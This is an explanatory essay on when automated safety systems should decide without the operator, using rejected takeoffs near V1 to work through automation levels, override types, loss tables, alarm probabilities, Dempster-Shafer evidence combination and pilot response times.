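# When a safety system should decide alone: go/no-go decisions with too little time and information

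## What a go/no-go safety decision is and what it means to exclude the operator

A go/no-go decision is a choice between continuing an operation and stopping it, at a point where the choice will soon be difficult or impossible to reverse. Reactor operators, launch controllers and drivers who see brake lights ahead all make such decisions. A standard example is an engine-failure alert that comes on while an airliner is gathering speed for takeoff. The pilots can brake, or they can lift off on the remaining power and return to land. They have a second or two to choose, and the alert may be false. A machine can react faster, but its engineers have to settle how much of the decision to give it and what the pilots (the operators, in this case) may still do once it has acted.

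### V1 and the takeoff rule

The pilots' rule depends on a speed, V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the weather and the runway. If an engine fails below V1, they stop. At or above V1, they continue the takeoff and then make an emergency landing. The US regulations (eCFR, *Abbreviations and symbols*) define V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first stopping action, such as braking or cutting thrust, to stop within the calculated distance. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue after losing the critical engine and still reach the required height in the distance available. Manufacturers usually choose V1 so that the two distances are equal (Lacagnina, 2011, *High Time to Redefine V1*). On a runway only just long enough for the aircraft's weight, this leaves no spare distance for a late stop.

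Many writers call V1 the "takeoff decision speed", although pilots must already have decided by then. According to Lacagnina, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the term in 1998 because it suggested that pilots decide at V1. He petitioned the agency to adopt "takeoff action speed" instead. Near V1 a heavy jet covers 200 to 300 feet every second and is still accelerating, so a delay of a second or two uses up several hundred feet of runway, according to the FAA's *Takeoff Safety*, a guide for airline pilots. The certified stopping distances include time to recognise the failure and get the brakes, throttles and speedbrakes into position, but no extra time to decide after V1.

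In that second or two, the pilot must notice the alert, interpret it, decide whether it justifies stopping and, if it does, pull back the throttles. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, points out that pilots sometimes get the interpretation wrong. When the display reads "engine failure", the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1 but continue if it is above. A burst tyre or a bird strike can also produce symptoms like those of a failed engine.

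The FAA tells pilots not to attempt a stop past V1 unless they have reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly, and any system that automates this rule has to handle that exception. The training slides in ICAO's *Takeoff Safety* list eight grounds for stopping at low speed, including unusual noise and tyre failure. At high speed only two remain, an engine failure or fire and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. The second requires a judgement about the whole aircraft, which no single sensor can provide. In 2017 the crew of an MD-83 airliner rejected a takeoff above V1, and OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* counts this as the right decision. A machine that applied only the speed rule would have prevented them from stopping.

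### The two errors

A pilot can make the mistake of stopping a takeoff when it was safe to continue, or of continuing when it was necessary to stop. How serious either mistake is depends on when it happens. One crew in the FAA's guide rejected a takeoff at 5 knots because of a warning horn, reset the stabiliser trim and took off again without trouble. Another stopped from 155 knots after a bird strike, and heat from braking deflated most of the tyres. That counted as a success because the aircraft stayed on the runway. Stopping can also be the wrong choice only because the pilot decided too late.

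In the accident record, pilots wrongly stopping a takeoff is far more common than pilots wrongly continuing one. The FAA's guide covers 97 cases up to 2003 in which an airliner ran off the end of the runway after a rejected takeoff; 57 of them were accidents, which killed more than 400 people. In about 55% of the 97 cases the pilot began to stop above V1, and in roughly 52% the aircraft could have continued. One crew braked because a cockpit side window had come open four knots past V1, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire. The reviewers found virtually no commercial flight on which the pilots chose to continue the takeoff and the aircraft was unable to.

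These figures count bad outcomes but do not give the rate at which pilots choose wrongly, because airlines rarely report flights that continued despite a warning light and landed normally, and the FAA concedes that nobody can be certain how each rejected takeoff would have ended if the pilot had continued. The guide also warns against reading the record as advice to always continue the takeoff. Pilots get little practice at rejecting takeoffs because only about one takeoff in 3,000 ends in a stop, and more than three quarters of those stops begin at 80 knots or less. A long-haul pilot with eight departures a month can expect one rejected takeoff in 30 years.

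### The levels of automation

Engineers usually describe how work is divided between a pilot and a machine with a ten-level scale, which runs from the pilot doing everything to the machine doing everything. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table paraphrases a later, simplified version by Sheridan. It adds level 6.5, which Inagaki and two colleagues proposed in 1997 for emergencies in which the machine must act at once but should not surprise the operator. Inagaki (2005) gives the expanded list in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*.

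| Level | What the computer does | The operator's say before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Decides |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Decides |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Decides |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator agrees | Must consent |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | May veto |
| 6.5 | Announces the action while carrying it out | None |
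| 7 | Acts, then always reports | None |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if the operator asks | None |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if its program so determines | None |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator | None |

The operator loses the veto just above level 6, but Inagaki places the break with human authority at level 6 itself. This is defensible, because up to level 5 the machine acts only with the operator's consent, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects. A veto is also useful only if the operator has time to use it. If a pilot needs three seconds to understand an announcement and the machine allows two, a design classified as level 6 works like level 7 in practice.

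Inagaki's example of a lane-keeping system in a car shows how much can change from one level to the next. Suppose the computer detects that the driver has stopped steering and grown inattentive, so that it would be safer to give the steering back. At level 4 the computer remarks that the driver seems bored, and at level 5 it offers to hand over the steering. At level 6 it announces that it will hand over in a few seconds, and at level 7 it reports the handover afterwards. At level 8 or above it says nothing, and the driver may drift towards the edge of the lane still expecting the car to correct. The driver is meant to end up steering in every case, but the levels describe who controls the decision, which can differ from who does the work.

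One system can also sit at different levels for different jobs. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, tracks nearby aircraft and works out an escape manoeuvre automatically, but it only advises the pilots to climb or descend. They may disregard the advice, which puts TCAS at level 4. During takeoff, the automation goes further at an earlier stage, by withholding information. If an engine catches fire, the aircraft can hold back the fire bell until it has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1. The pilots keep full authority over the throttles, but during that time they lack a warning that might have led them to use that authority.

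### Four kinds of exclusion

The scale covers who approves an action before it happens, but not whether the operator could have switched the function off earlier or can stop the action partway through. "The pilot can override it" can therefore mean several things, and a design may allow only one of them.

Suppose an airliner had a system that could abort a takeoff on its own. The pilots might be unable to disable it before the flight. They might be able to disable it but, if they left it on, be unable to veto a decision to stop. They might be unable to interrupt the stop, so that pushing the throttles forward had no effect once the brakes were on. Or they might be unable to reverse the result, because the aircraft had slowed and too little runway remained to regain takeoff speed.

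These powers require different things of the operator. The operator can disable a function in advance, without time pressure, but also without knowing which emergency will come. To veto an action, the operator must judge a particular alert correctly within seconds. To interrupt one, the operator must also notice that it has begun and know how to stop it. In 1994 an Airbus crashed at Nagoya after the pilot unintentionally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. Inagaki writes that the pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it. He pushed the aircraft down while the autopilot pulled it up.

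Whether a decision can be reversed often depends more on physics than on design. In its guide, the FAA describes a captain who tried to reject a takeoff and found one thrust lever stuck. His aircraft was light and accelerating fast, so he restored thrust on the other engine and flew away safely. In a heavier aircraft he might not have had that option, whatever the cockpit controls allowed. The FAA says it does not include the story to encourage pilots to change their minds halfway through a stop.

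The Aegis weapon system, which defends warships, is a clearer example of how a person can hold one power over a system without another. Inagaki describes three modes. One is manual. In another, the machine prepares the weapon and a person must press the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, the system fires without anyone's intervention, because a person might not finish the required actions in time. A captain who is free to pick the mode can disable automatic fire in advance, but gives up the power to veto it by choosing the fully automatic mode.

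### Final authority, and Rouse's objection

Many aviation specialists regard most of these exclusions as mistakes in principle. Under the doctrine of human-centred automation, which Inagaki attributes to Charles Billings and David Woods, "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". Billings, a NASA researcher, presented the concept for cockpits in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991).

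The main argument for keeping people in command is that they are responsible for the outcome. An article in the air-safety magazine HindSight applies this to air traffic controllers, who must remain in command because they are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Controllers must therefore take an active part and know what is going on, and the automation must be predictable enough for them to monitor. *issues concerning human centered* (2017), an online text with a similar view, points out that a designer may need only a line or two of source code to take away a pilot's authority, while the pilot remains responsible for the outcome.

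This is a strong argument about fairness but a weaker one about safety, since it would hold even if the person in command made worse decisions than the machine. One could also keep authority and responsibility together by transferring both. Inagaki also gives a safety reason, which is that computers fail through broken hardware, faulty software or bad data. If a computer holds the authority, the operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work. The importance of this reason depends on how often the machine is wrong compared with the person, and engineers can measure both.

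William Rouse, who worked on computer aids for pilots, described another difficulty in a 1988 passage that Inagaki quotes. People need help most when they are overloaded, but then they have "few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Someone with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise the machine could probably have done the task alone. Rouse concluded that the aid will sometimes have to start by itself. A pilot at V1 who had to request or approve help would use up the time it was meant to save.

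The laboratory results that Inagaki summarises are mixed on whether the person or the machine should decide when automation takes over. Tired people were less likely to switch on automation meant to help them, and machine-initiated help could work better when the workload jumped without warning. In another experiment, people managed a task more efficiently when they chose when to hand over part of their work. These were tasks such as tracking and monitoring, which are very different from a choice that becomes irreversible in two seconds. In Inagaki's own analysis of takeoffs, authority passes between pilot and machine according to the situation.

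Rouse's objection is also limited. It supports letting the machine begin without a request, but gives no reason to stop a pilot from cancelling what the machine has begun if the pilot has attention to spare and can see that the alert is false. Existing designs already separate the two matters. TCAS chooses a manoeuvre, and the pilot may refuse it. On some combat aircraft, the pilot first gets a warning to pull up, and the computer takes control only if the pilot does not respond. A designer therefore has to decide separately who should decide first and whether the other may override that decision.

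## Describing the decision: possible states, uncertain alarms and losses

When an engine-failure alert comes on at 120 knots, the pilot has to work out whether the engine has really failed and then what to do. Inagaki, borrowing from research on how people decide in real settings, calls the first a situation-diagnostic decision and the second an action-selection decision. A pilot can get the first right and the second wrong, for example by recognising a failed engine and then braking above V1. In a formal model, the diagnosis depends on probabilities, and the choice of action also depends on losses. To compare a pilot with a machine, a designer needs figures for the probabilities and the losses.

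### The loss table

The decision is usually written as a table with the possible true states in the rows, the available actions in the columns and a loss in each cell. The table here uses invented figures for a takeoff still well below V1. One unit is the loss from one low-speed stop.

| True state | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Engine has failed | 1 | 100 |
| Engine is sound | 1 | 0 |

Stopping has a loss of 1 whether or not the engine has failed, because the airline pays for the delay and the brake inspection in both cases. Continuing with a failed engine has a loss of 100 because the aircraft may not reach flying speed before the runway ends. That figure is an average over the possible outcomes, from a laboured climb to a fatal crash.

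The rows describe the state of the engine. The alarm is only evidence about which row is true, so a designer who used "alarm on" and "alarm off" as the rows would be assuming that the alarm is always right.

The choice depends on two differences within the table. L_false is the extra loss from stopping when it was safe to continue, here 1 − 0 = 1. L_miss is the extra loss from continuing when it was necessary to stop, here 100 − 1 = 99, because a pilot who correctly stops still incurs a loss of 1. Only the ratio between the two affects the decision, so the designer does not have to put a monetary value on a life, but does have to say how many unnecessary stops are as bad as one missed failure. A review panel can debate that number much more easily when it is stated than when it is implicit in an alarm setting.

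### How likely an alarm is to be true

Three quantities determine how far to trust an alarm. The base rate, b, is the proportion of takeoffs in which the engine fails. The detection rate, d, is the proportion of failures that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the proportion of takeoffs with a sound engine in which the alarm goes off anyway. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(danger, given an alarm) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

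The top line is the proportion of all takeoffs with both a failure and an alarm. The bottom line is the proportion with an alarm for any reason.

Suppose the engine fails in one in 100,000 takeoffs, and the alarm detects 99% of failures but also goes off in one in 100,000 takeoffs with a working engine. Ten million takeoffs would then include 100 failures, of which the alarm would catch 99. The other 9,999,900 takeoffs would produce about 100 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 199 alarms would be true, so any given alarm has a 49.7% chance of being true, even though the alarm catches nearly every failure and almost never goes off without one.

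A better detection rate would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only one true alarm and bring the probability that an alarm is true to 50%. If engineers instead cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million, there would be 99 true alarms and 10 false ones, and the probability would rise to 91%. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, there would be 10,000 false alarms, and only 1% of all alarms would be true.

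An alarm set to respond to weaker signs misses fewer failures but goes off falsely more often, so engineers usually cannot reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a paper on automated alerts, this tradeoff is worse when hazards are rare, because keeping misses low then pushes the false-alarm rate up further.

A pilot often has evidence besides the alarm, such as a bang or a swing to one side. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to such evidence using odds. The odds of danger after an alarm are the odds beforehand multiplied by d/f, which is 99,000 in the example, so odds of about 1 to 100,000 become about 1 to 1. If the aircraft also swings, and a swing is 20 times as common with a failed engine as with a sound one, the odds become about 20 to 1, or 95%. The second multiplication is valid only if the two signs are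 independent. A burst tyre might produce both the swing and a false alert, and similar shared causes can make systems in which several sensors vote fail.

### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability of danger once the pilot or the machine has taken all the evidence into account. Stopping is the wrong choice with probability 1 − p, and costs L_false extra when it is wrong. Continuing is the wrong choice with probability p, and costs L_miss extra. Stopping therefore has the lower expected loss when

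p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

With the figures in the table, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. In the example, the probability that the alarm is true is 49.7%, far above the threshold, so the pilot should stop even though the alarm is about as likely to be false as true. If the two extra losses were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

With a low threshold, most stops may be unnecessary. If every alarm had a 2% chance of being true, the pilot would be right to stop each time, even though 49 stops in 50 would be unnecessary. The number of unnecessary stops is therefore a poor measure of a safety system unless one also knows the losses.

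### How passing V1 changes the losses

Once the aircraft has passed V1 on a runway only just long enough for its weight, the same two states and the same two actions have very different losses:

| True state | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Engine has failed | 100 | 5 |
| Engine is sound | 100 | 0 |

Stopping now carries a loss of 100 in either state because the aircraft will probably run off the end of the runway. Continuing with a failed engine carries a loss of only 5, for an emergency landing, because the aircraft is fast enough to fly on its remaining thrust. It must be able to reach a height of 35 feet within the takeoff distance on a dry runway, according to *Engine Failure During Takeoff*.

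In this table L_false is 100 and L_miss is 5 − 100 = −95. A negative L_miss means continuing is better even when the engine has certainly failed. The threshold formula gives 100 / (100 − 95) = 20, and since no probability can exceed 1, no engine alarm can justify stopping. The formula is safe only when both extra losses are positive, so a designer should check the signs first. A better engine sensor would not change the choice after V1, although the choice below V1 depends heavily on the sensor.

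In practice the losses change less abruptly than the two tables show. A light aircraft on a long runway has distance to spare, so stopping shortly after V1 may bring only a small loss. On a short runway, if a pilot hears the alert just below V1 and takes a second to respond, the losses in the second table already apply when the brakes come on.

Both tables also need a third row for the FAA's exception, an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. Suppose that in this state the loss is 1,000 for continuing and still 100 for stopping after V1. If the engines are sound and the chance of this state is c, continuing has an expected loss of 1,000 × c, so stopping is better once c exceeds 10%. With only two rows, an automatic system would have made the wrong decision in the 2017 MD-83 takeoff, however accurate its engine sensor was.

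### Comparing a person with a machine

The same arithmetic can help to decide who should do the detecting. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose a criterion based on expected value. It needs the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm for the person and for the machine. It also needs the base rate and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, which are the same for both. If one counts only the extra losses from errors, the expected loss per case is

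b × (miss rate) × L_miss + (1 − b) × (false-alarm rate) × L_false

and the job goes to whichever has the lower figure.

For a numerical comparison with invented figures, suppose that danger is present in one case in 1,000. The person misses 10% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of safe cases. The machine misses 1% and gives a false alarm in 1%. Over a million cases, they would make these errors:

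| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 1,000 dangers | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms, out of 999,000 safe cases | 999 | 9,990 |

The machine catches 90 more dangers than the person but gives 8,991 more false alarms, or about 100 extra false alarms for each extra danger caught. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the machine's loss is 14,990 units and the person's is 50,999, so the machine should do the job. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the person has the lower loss, at 5,999 units against the machine's 10,490.

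The base rate matters as much as the losses. If danger were ten times rarer, the machine would catch only 9 more dangers than the person but raise about 9,000 more false alarms, and the person would be the better choice even if a miss were 500 times as bad as a false alarm. A detector that works well at one plant may therefore be the wrong choice at a plant where faults are less frequent.

The comparison is fair only if each candidate uses a sensible alarm setting. Signal detection theory is the standard way to check this. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes its wide use for evaluating people, machines and combinations of the two. Under this theory, the best setting raises the alarm when the evidence is at least

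(1 − b) × L_false / (b × L_miss)

times as common in danger as in safety. With danger in one case in 1,000 and a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio is about 2. If an engineer had set the machine to require a ratio of 50, it would miss many dangers, and changing the setting might be cheaper than handing the job to a person.

The criterion's main omission is response time. A person who gives the right answer after four seconds scores the same as a machine that gives it at once. For takeoffs, a late stop needs its own loss rather than being counted as a miss. In the table for speeds above V1, a pilot who never reacts to a failed engine loses 5, while one who correctly diagnoses the failure but brakes too late loses 100. Inagaki's takeoff model allows for a separate loss for late stops.

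The criterion also needs error rates that hold in service, and a person's error rates can change once a machine is helping. Parasuraman and Riley describe overreliance on automation as misuse, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect, as people start to ignore the machine's advice (the "cry-wolf" effect). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person and a machine together may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. Sheridan and Parasuraman say that their method can also compare different modes of automation, so a designer could add a third column for a machine that alerts and a person who decides. The figures in that column would have to come from trials of the two working together, because they cannot be calculated from the person's and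 the machine's separate error rates. If the machine uses a learned model, its error rates in testing may also not hold in use.

Measured by expected loss, one disaster with a loss of 1,000 units is as bad as 1,000 nuisances with a loss of one unit each. A regulator may prefer to cap the probability of the disaster first, then compare expected losses only among the designs that meet the cap. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value.

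### What to do when the probabilities are unknown

For a new system or a very rare danger, reliable figures for these formulas may not exist. An engineer can first check whether the missing figure would change the decision. In the low-speed takeoff example, the pilot should stop on an alarm at any base rate above about one failure in ten million takeoffs. An engineer who assumed one in 100,000 could therefore have overestimated the rate by a factor of nearly 100 and still have given the pilot the right instruction.

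When the missing figure does matter, analysts often treat danger and safety as equally likely. This gives an untested sensor the same 50% as a sensor that long service has shown to be right half the time. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes these two cases. An analyst distributes a total weight of 1 among the possible conclusions and may leave some of it uncommitted. In safety work, the weights usually come from empirical studies or experts' numerical estimates, according to Rakowsky (2007) in *Fundamentals of the Dempster-Shafer theory and its applications to system safety*. Using the theory does not make the experts' estimates more accurate.

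The belief in danger is the weight that directly supports danger. The plausibility of danger is that weight plus any uncommitted weight, which equals 1 minus the belief in safety. Analysts commonly treat belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits on the true probability of danger. If the analyst leaves no weight uncommitted, the two limits are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

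Suppose the evidence assigns 0.35 to danger and 0.15 to safety and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The belief in danger is then 0.35 and its plausibility is 0.85. If the stopping threshold is below 0.35, the system should stop, and if it is above 0.85, the system should continue. If the threshold is between these values, the evidence does not settle the decision, and the designer needs a policy for acting in ignorance.

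*Interdependence between safety-control policy and multiple-sensor schemes via Dempster-Shafer theory* (Inagaki, 1991) distinguishes two such policies. Under a fault-warning policy, the system continues unless the evidence shows danger. Under a safety-preservation policy, it stops unless the evidence shows safety. *巨大システムの信頼性・安全性設計のための不確実性推論と情報制御*, the project's summary in the Japanese research-grant database KAKEN, uses plainer names that translate as "danger-proving" and "safety-proving".

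The two policies lead to opposite decisions in the example above if the two extra losses are equal. The threshold is then 0.5, and we treat the evidence as showing a state when the belief in that state exceeds 0.5. The fault-warning policy continues because the belief in danger is only 0.35, while the safety-preservation policy stops because the belief in safety is only 0.15. Both policies use the same beliefs and differ only in how they treat the half that is not committed to either state.

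Uncommitted weight can come from sensors that contradict each other, and then the result depends on how the analyst combines them. Suppose a vibration sensor puts 0.7 on a failed engine and leaves 0.3 uncommitted, while a thrust sensor puts 0.5 on a sound engine and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. If the sensors are independent, the analyst multiplies their weights:

| | Thrust sensor: sound (0.5) | Thrust sensor: uncommitted (0.5) |
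|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor: failed (0.7) | Contradiction, 0.35 | Failed, 0.35 |
| Vibration sensor: uncommitted (0.3) | Sound, 0.15 | Uncommitted, 0.15 |

Ronald Yager's rule adds the contradictory weight of 0.35 to the uncommitted weight, which gives the figures in the example. Dempster's original rule discards the contradictory weight and scales up the rest so that it adds to 1. With the same sensor readings, the belief in a failed engine then rises from 0.35 to 0.54, which is above the threshold, so the fault-warning policy stops as well.

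Discarding contradictions can produce absurd results. In Lotfi Zadeh's example, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Inagaki derived a general rule for combining evidence that includes Dempster's and Yager's as special cases. He proved that the best rule depends on which of the two policies the system follows, and that a rule poorly suited to the policy can make a plant less safe. An engineer therefore needs to know the policy when choosing the software that merges the sensor readings.

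Itoh and Inagaki (1997), in *Optimization of Belief Revision for Safety-control of a Large-complex Plant*, proved that the best rule for assuring a plant's safety does not always minimise its expected loss. In their 1998 paper, *Evidential Theoretic Revision of Beliefs under a Mixed Strategy for Safety-Control*, the decision-maker chooses between the two policies at random, with set probabilities. The best combination rule then depends on the evidence that arrives, so engineers cannot choose it in advance. This is a practical objection to mixing the policies in a system that must act within seconds, because its engineers will want to test the rule beforehand.

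These results are proofs about models, and they assume that someone can assign sensible weights. For a designer without such weights, the distinction between the two policies is more useful than the proofs. Every automatic system does something when its evidence is inconclusive, and the designer should choose that behaviour deliberately.

Another response to poor evidence is to collect more. According to the KAKEN summary, Inagaki's project went on to study systems that gather extra information to tell true alarms from false ones, and how the resulting delay affects control of the plant. The low-speed takeoff table shows roughly how little delay is acceptable. If an alarm has an even chance of being true, a perfect check would avoid the loss from a false stop half the time, saving 0.5 units on average. If the check had a probability x of making a necessary stop too late, and a late stop were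 as bad as a miss, it would add an average loss of 0.5 × x × 99 units. The check is therefore worth making only if x is below about 1%.

### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers often avoid these calculations by making a system fail safe, so that any fault or doubt leads to a harmless state. For example, a railway signal can be designed to turn red when its power fails. This approach works when one column of the loss table has a tolerable loss in every row. Well below V1, the column for stopping meets this condition, because its loss is 1 whatever the state of the engine.

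After V1 on a short runway, no such column exists. Stopping has a loss of 100 in every row, and continuing has a loss of 1,000 if the aircraft cannot fly. The designer cannot simply follow the instruction to fail safe and has to go back to the probabilities. A self-driving car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane whenever its sensors disagree has the same problem, and so would an aircraft that shut down an engine on every fire alarm just after lifting off. A policy of stopping unless the evidence shows that continuing is safe is unjustified in such cases, because it depends on stopping being harmless.

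The vocabulary of reliability engineering can hide this assumption. Wang and Inagaki (1993) compare four alarm system designs by their "fail-safe" and "fail-dangerous" failures, and prove that a suitable combination of alarm display and policy can minimise both kinds at once. A false alarm that shuts down a healthy plant is usually called a fail-safe failure, and silence during a real fault a fail-dangerous one. For an engine-failure alarm above V1, however, these labels are the wrong way round. A missed engine failure does little harm, but a false alarm that leads the pilot to brake may put the aircraft off the end of the runway.

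Designers can sometimes create a safe column. A self-driving car might slow down and pull onto the hard shoulder instead of stopping in its lane. An airline can load the aircraft more lightly or use a longer runway, which leaves spare distance and makes a stop survivable for a little longer after V1.

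## Measuring the time available and the time a person needs

A designer has to measure how much time the situation leaves for a decision and how long people take to make one, because error rates alone do not show whether a correct decision comes in time.

### Working back from the last moment

The time window starts at the first usable sign of danger and ends at the last moment when action can still work. The designer finds that last moment from the physics of the operation, then subtracts from the window the time the equipment needs, such as a sensor's processing delay or the time a valve takes to move. The remaining time, w, is available to whoever makes the decision.

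Suppose an automated car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead. If braking slows it by 6 metres a second every second, the car needs 75 metres to stop. That leaves 75 metres, or 2.5 seconds, before full braking has to begin. If the sensors and brakes take half a second to respond, w is two seconds. A driver who had been reading would have to look up, understand the scene and press the pedal in that time.

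The start of the available time is harder to determine, because people do not always treat a sign of danger as a reason to act. In Inagaki's example, a car on adaptive cruise control is following another vehicle when a third vehicle cuts in between them. A driver who believes the system has detected the third vehicle may wait for it to brake. If the system is still following the original vehicle, the driver's first usable sign is that the car does not brake, which comes later than the cut-in. Inagaki concludes that the display should show which vehicle the system is following. This would give the driver more time to act without any change to the brakes.

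### The probability of responding in time

Let T be the time a person takes from the first usable sign to the completed control movement. F(w) is the probability that the person responds within w:

F(w) = P(T ≤ w)

If F(2) is 0.7, 70% of people respond within two seconds and 30% are too late. The average response time does not give this figure. Suppose every pilot in one group takes between 1.8 and 2.2 seconds, with an average of 2. In another group, nine pilots in ten take 1.5 seconds and the tenth takes 6.5, so the average is also 2. With a window of 2.5 seconds, everyone in the first group is in time, but only 90% of the second group is. With a window of 1.6 seconds, everyone in the first group is too late, but 90% of the second group is still in time.

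F(w) may never reach 1, however long the window, because some people do not notice the sign at all. F(w) also differs between tasks and between alert and distracted people, so a designer needs measurements from people in the state they are likely to be in when an emergency begins.

F(w) counts all fast responses, including wrong ones. Masson's *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun* relays an account of a takeoff from London Gatwick on 28 June 2024. When the automated voice called "V1", the first officer pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving his hand to the control column. He briefly pushed them forward again, then rejected the takeoff above V1. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left and a brake fire. The first officer had experience on the aircraft type and could not explain why he had done this. A trial that measured only speed would have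 recorded a prompt response, so trials should score each response for correctness as well. Multiplying F(w) by an overall accuracy rate is not enough, because people who answer quickly may make more mistakes than people who take longer.

### What one second costs on the runway

At 150 knots an aircraft covers about 77 metres a second. Suppose it is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, or about 4 knots each second, which is within the 3 to 6 knots that the FAA gives for a heavy aircraft near V1, and that full braking would slow it at 3 metres per second squared. If the pilot brakes one second late, the aircraft covers 78 metres during the delay and starts braking 2 metres a second faster, which adds 52 metres to its stopping distance. The delay therefore uses 130 metres of runway.

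For any speed v, acceleration a, braking rate b and delay t, the calculation is

extra distance = (1 + a/b) × (v × t + ½ × a × t²)

With no runway to spare, the aircraft in the example would run off the end at about 54 knots. Halving the delay would halve the extra distance but reduce that speed only to 38 knots, because the speed depends on the square root of the distance. Even a half-second delay can therefore lead to a serious accident.

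Manufacturers allow for some of this when they calculate the certified stopping distance. Their test pilots and the regulator's accelerate to a chosen speed, cut the fuel to one engine and stop. The manufacturer averages at least six of these runs. The time from first braking to raised speedbrakes is typically a second or less, but these pilots know they are going to stop. Manufacturers therefore also allow at least one second for an airline pilot to recognise the failure. On newer types, they add the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds, to allow for slower handling of the controls. According to the FAA, the published distance is usually 400 to 600 feet longer than the one flown in the tests.

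This method combines an average with a fixed allowance, and it does not give the proportion of airline pilots the allowance covers. Calculating that proportion would require F(w) for pilots who do not know that an engine is about to fail.

The window depends on when the failure happens. For an aircraft gaining 4 knots a second, a failure 8 knots below V1 leaves about two seconds and one 40 knots below leaves about ten, less any delay in the alert. With the acceleration in the example, the run to 150 knots takes about 39 seconds. If failures were equally likely at any moment in the run, about one in ten would happen in the last four seconds before V1. In most of the other cases a person would have time to respond, so a designer may need automatic stopping only for a short part of the takeoff.

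### How late pilots stop

Both the frequency of rejected takeoffs and the share that pilots begin too late are uncertain. Nobody keeps complete records for the world's airlines. The FAA estimates that one takeoff in 3,000 is rejected. In *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (2010), van Es, an analyst at the Dutch aerospace laboratory, uses pilots' reports to estimate one in 1,800. The FAA also estimates that only about 2% of rejections begin above 120 knots.

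Van Es collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the pilot began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft did not stop on the runway. Because he included only late stops, his sample cannot show how often pilots stop late. The FAA's collection of 97 overruns is better evidence on that question. The pilot began to stop above V1 in about 55% of them, but this collection also leaves out late stops that ended safely.

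His sample is more useful for judging the decisions themselves. In 1993 the industry published a training package intended to reduce wrong decisions, and van Es compared the years before and after. With hindsight, he classed 51% of the earlier stops and 44% of the later ones as wrong, but he could not classify 16% of the earlier cases and 24% of the later ones. Among the cases he could classify, the proportion of wrong stops fell only from 60% to 58%. The rate of such accidents and incidents per takeoff fell by about a quarter, but van Es points out that better engines, better tyres and the suppression of minor warnings during takeoff could also explain this.

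Van Es found that in 17% of the earlier cases and 11% of the later ones, the pilot decided before V1 to stop but began stopping after it. Better judgement would not have helped these pilots, but a machine that acted as soon as they had decided might have.

For response times, van Es cites a simulator study that Qantas published in 1970. The pilots thought they were making a normal takeoff, but an engine failed just before V1.

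| Time taken | From engine failure to first call | From first call to pilot's action |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 seconds | 86% | 65% |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 12% | 18% |
| More than 4 seconds | 2% | 17% |

The total time is the sum of the two stages, and the percentages only set limits on it. The second stage alone took two seconds or more in 35% of trials, so F(2) is at most 0.65. It took more than four seconds in 17%, so F(4) is at most 0.83. At most 49% of trials had a stage that took two seconds or more, so in at least 51% the two stages together took less than four seconds. F(4) is therefore between 0.51 and 0.83. If an engine failed four seconds before V1, between 17% and 49% of these pilots would have acted too late.

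These figures are old, and van Es does not give the number of pilots. Pilots in a simulator also half expect something to fail, so the times in service could be longer. Van Es compares the simulator times with five real accidents, in which the total time from recognising the problem to acting was 0.8, 2.1, 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0 seconds. The average is 2.8 seconds, which would have been too short in three of the five cases if a designer had allowed exactly that long. A sample of accidents will contain more slow responses than a sample of all rejected takeoffs, but these times do not include the time taken to notice the problem.

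Response times may also be longest when the least time is available. Van Es cites an experiment by Harris and Khan, who called for a stop at various speeds while experienced airline pilots flew a simple Boeing 747 simulator. On average, the pilots responded faster as speed rose, then more slowly again as the aircraft approached V1. The experiment measured only the response to a spoken call, not the time needed to detect or diagnose a fault.

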